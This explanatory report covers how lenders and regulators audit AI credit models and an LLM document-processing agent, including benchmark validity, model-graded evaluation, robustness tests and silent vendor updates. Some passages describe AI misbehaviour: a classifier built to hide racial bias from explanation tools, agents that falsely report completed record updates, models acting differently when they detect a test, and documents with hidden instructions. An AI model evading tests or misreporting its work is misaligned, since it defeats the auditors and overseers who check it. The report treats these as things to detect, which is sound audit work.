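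Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send queries sees a sample of the system's behaviour and has little basis for generalising from it. Suppose a coding error gives one loan applicant in 5,000 the wrong prediction. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has an 18% chance of including at least one such applicant, and needs about 15,000 applications for a 95% chance. The auditor must then recognise the prediction as wrong, whereas someone reading the code might spot the error in an afternoon.

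A system can also behave differently during a test. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with LIME and SHAP, which explain a model's decisions by submitting altered cases to it. Many of these cases are unrealistic, so software can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a classifier that judged real criminal defendants by race but switched to a harmless input whenever a case looked artificial. The explanations then often named the harmless input. An auditor with access to the code could have seen the switch.

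Casper and colleagues also note that an auditor with access to a neural network's parameters can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input do the most damage. An auditor with the training data, documentation and internal test results (outside-the-box access) can see which problems the developers already knew about and design tests around them. At a minimum, the researchers want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, because the meaning of a clean result depends on it.

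Companies have three main objections:

- **Confidentiality.** Code and training methods are trade secrets, and the training data may contain customers' personal details.
- **Security.** Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model, so every extra copy is another one to steal.
- **Cost.** Someone has to pay for the experts who examine the additional material and for secure facilities to do it in.

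Casper and colleagues propose practical ways to address confidentiality and security. Auditors can work on the company's premises, or send their programs to a system that runs them on the model and returns only the results. Contracts can bind auditors to secrecy, as they already do in finance. I find this persuasive, but the company still controls the computers, so the auditor needs some way to confirm that the model on them is the one customers use. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker engineered its cars to do well in tests. These arrangements also don't address cost, and a small lender may reasonably ask whether a full white-box audit is worth it.

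White-box access is probably not the first priority in auditing the loan model. Casper and colleagues were writing mainly about the most advanced AI systems, where attacks that use the parameters can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions don't. The lender's worst problems were a target that ignores defaults after the twelfth month, a field filled in after the loan went bad, and the missing outcomes of refused applicants. An auditor would find all of these in documents and records. White-box access would add exact checks of how income affects the prediction, which are useful but less urgent. A company may therefore have a fair case for refusing to hand over its parameters, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the definition of the target.

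Even with full access to a system, auditors still have to decide what counts as a pass. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues describe software that confirmed both claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
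|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Other people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of those, wrongly flagged | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

Flagged people in both groups have a 60% risk of reoffending, so the tool passes the developer's test. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, so the tool fails ProPublica's test. An auditor with full access to the code would still need someone to decide which test applies.

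### Who pays the auditor

In New York City, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Being paid for the audit does not disqualify an auditor. Because the law requires a new audit every year, an auditor who reports unfavorable results may lose the next contract.

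The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

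The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a chimney reading, because two honest auditors may choose different data. This arguably makes the incentive more dangerous, because a biased choice of data is easier to defend. New York could copy much of the scheme by collecting fees from employers, assigning auditors itself and repeating a random sample of the calculations.

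The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but it restricts their relationship with the auditor. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, though the platform still chooses its auditor. Validators at banks are often employees, so they are even less separate from the company whose work they check. Banks rely on the validators' standing within the bank and on supervisors who can examine their work.

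Much of the published experience with New York's law comes from companies that earn money from it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which developed the software they describe, and they hope to help other cities and states write similar laws. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep such advice secret. Such a review may well lead an employer to correct its mistakes, but it also means the employer can know its published audit is deficient when the public does not.

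### What US examiners asked in 2026

Public examiners do not depend on the bank for their next contract, and they can demand documents that no outside researcher would get. In June, Reuters reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks detailed questions about AI during routine examinations. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays the story, they wanted to know:

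- whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits
- whether the bank can shut the system down, and what it will do if the system fails
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards of governance and security.

Mortgage Professional America's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* adds, from the same Reuters report, that examiners asked about human oversight and now bring up AI in every bank examination. They rely on existing rules for model risk, vendors and consumer protection. The sources were anonymous and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, so the list of questions may be incomplete. The reported questions are mostly about whether the bank controls its AI, and few are about whether the predictions are right. Reuters's sources said the supervisors were only trying to learn how banks use AI.

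State regulators have gone further in writing down their questions. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its AI Supervisory Framework, a guide for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms (Targeted News Service). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of those banks are small, so the guide should reach banks well below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal agencies consider SR 26-2 most relevant. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that the guide also covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC issued its own AI guidance for examiners in November, according to *US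 bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

In a similar effort, insurance regulators in twelve states began piloting an AI questionnaire for insurers in March 2026, according to minutes of their national association, the NAIC. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Each state can change or add questions. This helps examiners who know the local market, but it will make answers hard to compare across states, because differences may come from the wording of the questions.

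None of these guides shows how well banks or insurers manage AI. Bank examination findings in the US are confidential, so outsiders are unlikely to learn how many lenders gave poor answers. The value of an examination depends heavily on whether the examiner asks for an assurance or a document. The invented lender can truthfully say yes if an examiner asks whether it tests its model against outcomes. But if asked for the latest back-test and the dated record of its acceptance criterion, it has to produce a table with 460 defaults against a forecast of 400 and show that it set the criterion before it knew the result.

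## Applying these checks to language models and agents

Suppose the invented lender buys an assistant built on a vendor's large language model, a neural network that generates text in response to instructions. The assistant reads the payslips and tax returns that applicants upload, enters their income and debts into the loan model, and emails applicants when a document is missing. It is an agent because it takes actions as well as producing text.

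Most checks on the loan model rely on things the assistant lacks. The lender can check the loan model's answer to its one question after a year, but the assistant does several jobs, and nobody has a record of the correct email to send about a missing payslip. The assistant may also read the same smudged payslip differently on two occasions. The vendor doesn't disclose the model's training data, so the validator can't review how the developers selected the data or rule out that the model has already seen the test questions. The vendor can also change the model after the lender has tested it. Post-hoc explanations don't replace these checks, because they can mislead even about much simpler models.

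### The US position

SR 26-2 applies to the loan model but not to the assistant. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank's risk management to determine suitable controls. This exclusion is awkward for the lender's system, because a wrong income figure from the assistant can cause a wrong refusal just as a badly fitted tree can. A validator can partly work around the exclusion by treating the assistant as a source of data for the loan model, since the guidance covers the quality of a model's inputs.

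On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities, so the term includes ordinary customer service chatbots. The framework has 16 components, including model risk management, performance monitoring, testing and vendor risk. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in SR 26-2 already cover other models.

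Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they do not have to use it to assess their own systems. An auditor therefore can't fail a bank for departing from it, but it does show what examiners may ask about. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles may be useful for these systems, with the scope and frequency of the work adjusted for outputs that vary and vendor models that keep changing. Monitoring could cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance.

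As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have issued their planned request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) promised it "in the near future" in April, and the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned in July.

### Purpose and permissions

The validator reviews what the lender allows a general-purpose model to do, because such a model has no single intended use. Morrison Foerster lists the points a bank may document under the OCC's framework, including what the system is and is not for, who can start it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. For the lender's assistant, part of that document might look like this.

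| Action | Mistake the lender fears | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read uploaded documents | Mixing up two applicants | Access to one applicant's file at a time |
| Enter income in the loan model | A wrong refusal | A clerk confirms any figure more than 10% away from the one on the form |
| Email an applicant | Sending one person's payslip to another | Only to the address on the application, with no attachments |
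| Change a loan decision | An unauthorised loan | Not permitted |

The validator then has to find out what enforces each limit. If the lender has only written "do not send attachments" in the assistant's instructions, the model will probably comply most of the time. If the email software rejects attachments from the assistant's account, none will go out whatever the model generates. The validator can test this by trying to send one from that account.

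Permissions also matter more than how advanced the model is. In the framework, the OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The lender could therefore reduce its risk a good deal, without changing the model, by having the assistant draft emails for a clerk to send. This only helps if the clerk reads the drafts, which a validator can test by slipping 20 faulty ones into a normal week's work and counting how many the clerk stops.

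### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

Vendors usually support claims about a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

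- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks
- 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also can't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

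A high score can mislead when a benchmark tests a narrower task than its name implies. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones.

Suppose the lender's vendor reports a score of 96% on a benchmark of "document understanding". The validator finds that the test items are clean, printed invoices. Many of the lender's self-employed applicants send photographs of handwritten accounts, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model reads their documents. The benchmark may also mark a correct figure as wrong because the model wrote "3,000 a month" and the answer key has "3000". About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required structured output such as JSON, which can be hard for a model to produce whatever the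 question. In addition, 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the questions were in the model's training data.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from the social sciences for checking whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on benchmarks for the same ability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If the document benchmark ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does, it may be measuring mostly general ability rather than the ability to read documents.

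A lender rarely has enough models to run that analysis. It can instead test its four shortlisted models on 200 of its own past applications and check whether they rank in the same order as on the benchmark. Four models would match by chance only one time in 24. The vendor is also unlikely to have trained on those applications, because the lender has never published them. If the benchmark turns out to be a poor guide, the lender can use the more relevant results from its own applications instead.

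### Grading samples of work

Outcome testing is straightforward for some of the assistant's work. A clerk can read the payslip and compare the income with the figure the assistant entered. The validator should check the figure in the loan model's database, because an agent may report that it has updated a record when it has not.

There is no single right way to write an email, so the lender has to draw a random sample and grade each email against written criteria. Human grading is slow and expensive, and many developers now use a second language model to grade instead. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a model as a grader at least in part.

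A model grader makes mistakes, and the lender has to measure them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a method that needs a calibration set, a sample of work that both people and the model have graded. From this the validator estimates the grader's sensitivity *s* (the share of good emails it accepts) and specificity *c* (the share of bad emails it rejects). If *a* is the true share of good emails, then

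share accepted = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *c*)

and therefore

*a* = (share accepted + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose people grade 300 emails and find 200 good and 100 bad. The model accepts 190 of the good ones and rejects 60 of the bad ones, so *s* is 95% and *c* is 60%. It then grades 1,000 new emails and accepts 840. The corrected share of good emails is 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%. Reporting the uncorrected 84% would have put the share of bad emails at 16% instead of 20%.

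The correction also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Treating all 840 acceptances as correct gives a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 86%, which excludes the corrected figure. Allowing for error in *s* and *c* widens the interval to about 73% to 87%. Most of the additional width comes from the small calibration set and dividing by 0.55. With a poor grader whose sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.2, the validator would divide by 0.2, which would multiply every sampling error by five.

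Using one calibration set to compare two systems can make the comparison less accurate. For example, a grader might catch far fewer of assistant B's bad emails than assistant A's if B's are fluent and plausible while A's contain obvious mistakes.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good emails | 80% | 80% |
| Good emails the grader accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Bad emails the grader rejects | 80% | 40% |
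| Share of all emails the grader accepts | 80% | 88% |
| Share after correcting both with a specificity of 60% | 73% | 87% |

The assistants are equally good, but B appears to lead by 8 points, and the shared correction increases that lead to nearly 15. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using shared calibration by default. It recommends reporting how much the grader's quality differs between the systems, with a confidence interval. A large difference is a strong sign that each system needs its own calibration set.

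Outputs that vary between runs are a separate problem from grading errors. One assistant might misread the same 10% of payslips every time, while another misreads any given payslip one time in ten. Both are 90% accurate, but if the lender has the assistant read each payslip twice and sends disagreements to a clerk, it can catch many of the second assistant's mistakes and none of the first's. The validator has to run the same documents several times to tell the two assistants apart.

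### New users, reworded prompts and faulty documents

Shift and corruption tests carry over fairly well, because the validator can still change one thing and observe the effect. For a language model, the validator can change who uses it, how they word their requests, and which documents it reads.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) shows how much users can affect a system's results. In this randomised trial, 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Given the full scenarios directly, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Some users left out important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. A lender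 that tests its assistant only with questions its own staff have written could miss the same problem.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reworded complete instructions as smaller pieces and revealed them over several messages, as people often do. The average performance of 15 models across six kinds of task fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording was not the main cause.

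Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how six models handle faulty documents. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the settings. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Reducing the randomness of the outputs made no significant difference, so making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

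The models in these experiments are well out of date, and current ones may do much better, but the designs are still worth copying. The lender could plant a payslip from an employer that doesn't exist, or a tax return whose total doesn't match its parts, and count how often the assistant enters the figure without comment.

A validator also has to separate the effect of a change from the model's ordinary variation. Suppose the validator rewords 500 applicants' questions without altering their meaning. The assistant's answers change from right to wrong on 30 questions and from wrong to right on 10, so accuracy falls by 4 points. But when the validator submits the original questions a second time, 24 answers change anyway, so perhaps 16 of the 40 changes are due to the rewording. The fall in accuracy is probably still real, because random changes should go about equally in both directions, and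 a split of 30 to 10 would be very unusual by chance.

### Rare and costly failures

The failure the lender fears most is an email that reveals one applicant's finances to another. Suppose the validator runs the assistant on 300 independently chosen applications and it never does this. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

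*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. With 12,000 applicants a year, a rate of 1% would mean 120 disclosures. The test can't rule that out, although the true number may well be zero. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or about one disclosure a year, the validator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

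The runs have to be independent. If the validator used 30 applications and ran each ten times, the 300 results would measure how consistent the assistant is on those 30, but the bound for applications in general would be closer to 10%.

It also applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose 2% of real applications come from couples who upload each other's documents, and the sample was drawn from single applicants. The test says nothing about the couples, so in the worst case the assistant fails on all of them, and the overall bound is

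0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

Adding another 10,000 single applicants would barely tighten the bound, because nearly all of what remains comes from the couples. The validator should instead test unusual cases, including documents with hidden instructions for the assistant. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and no number of clean test runs can rule that out.

For a failure this serious, a limit on permissions is often better evidence than a test. If the email software accepts only the applicant's own address and blocks attachments, the assistant can't send a payslip to a stranger. It could still quote another person's income in the email, but only if it can open other people's files.

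### Updates after the test

All of these results describe the system on the day of the test. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined disclosures about later changes from nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a way to keep a customer on a fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one described in the safety documents.

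Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Even if the model stays the same, its behaviour can change when the vendor edits the hidden instructions, adjusts a safety filter or routes requests differently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests.

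Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, and a large bank may get more information from its vendor by contract. One of them did the scoring and the other checked the evidence. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

A customer can detect many changes without the vendor's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. These vary slightly between requests, so they compare averages over repeated requests and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. On deliberately altered models, the method distinguished changed from unchanged versions with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that uses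 longer replies. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 for a model at GPT-4.1's prices, while the other method would cost $146.

The researchers then monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among 14 services hosted by Fireworks and 11 among 71 hosted by Chutes. Auditors can use the method only on services that return the necessary probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway. Auditors also can't tell from an alarm whether the change matters, because either new hardware or a new model can trigger one.

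To find that out, the lender has to rerun its own tests. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure, the share of saved test cases for which the new version chooses a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person:

*D* = P( outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version )

If the assistant sent 50 of 1,000 saved applications to a clerk before the update and processes 40 of those itself afterwards, with no other change, *D* is 4%. This may be harmless, for example if the new version reads handwriting better, but someone should check those 40 applications. *D* doesn't measure changes in content. If an assistant starts entering monthly income as annual income, it still answers every time, so *D* would be zero even while the loan model rejected good customers. The lender therefore also has to compare the figures with verified ones.

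A single average can also hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) examines shifts in a model's general tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, and reports a case where an overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few of those tendencies. As with the reworded questions, the lender should first run the old version twice to learn how many results change by chance.

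*Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets the customer's safety and performance standards. This works well if the lender can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. If the vendor changes the model without changing its name, the lender can only discover the change afterwards and switch the assistant off, so clerks must still be able to process applications by hand. Before buying, the lender should ask for a fixed version and notice of changes to the model, filters and hidden instructions, with enough time to repeat its tests.
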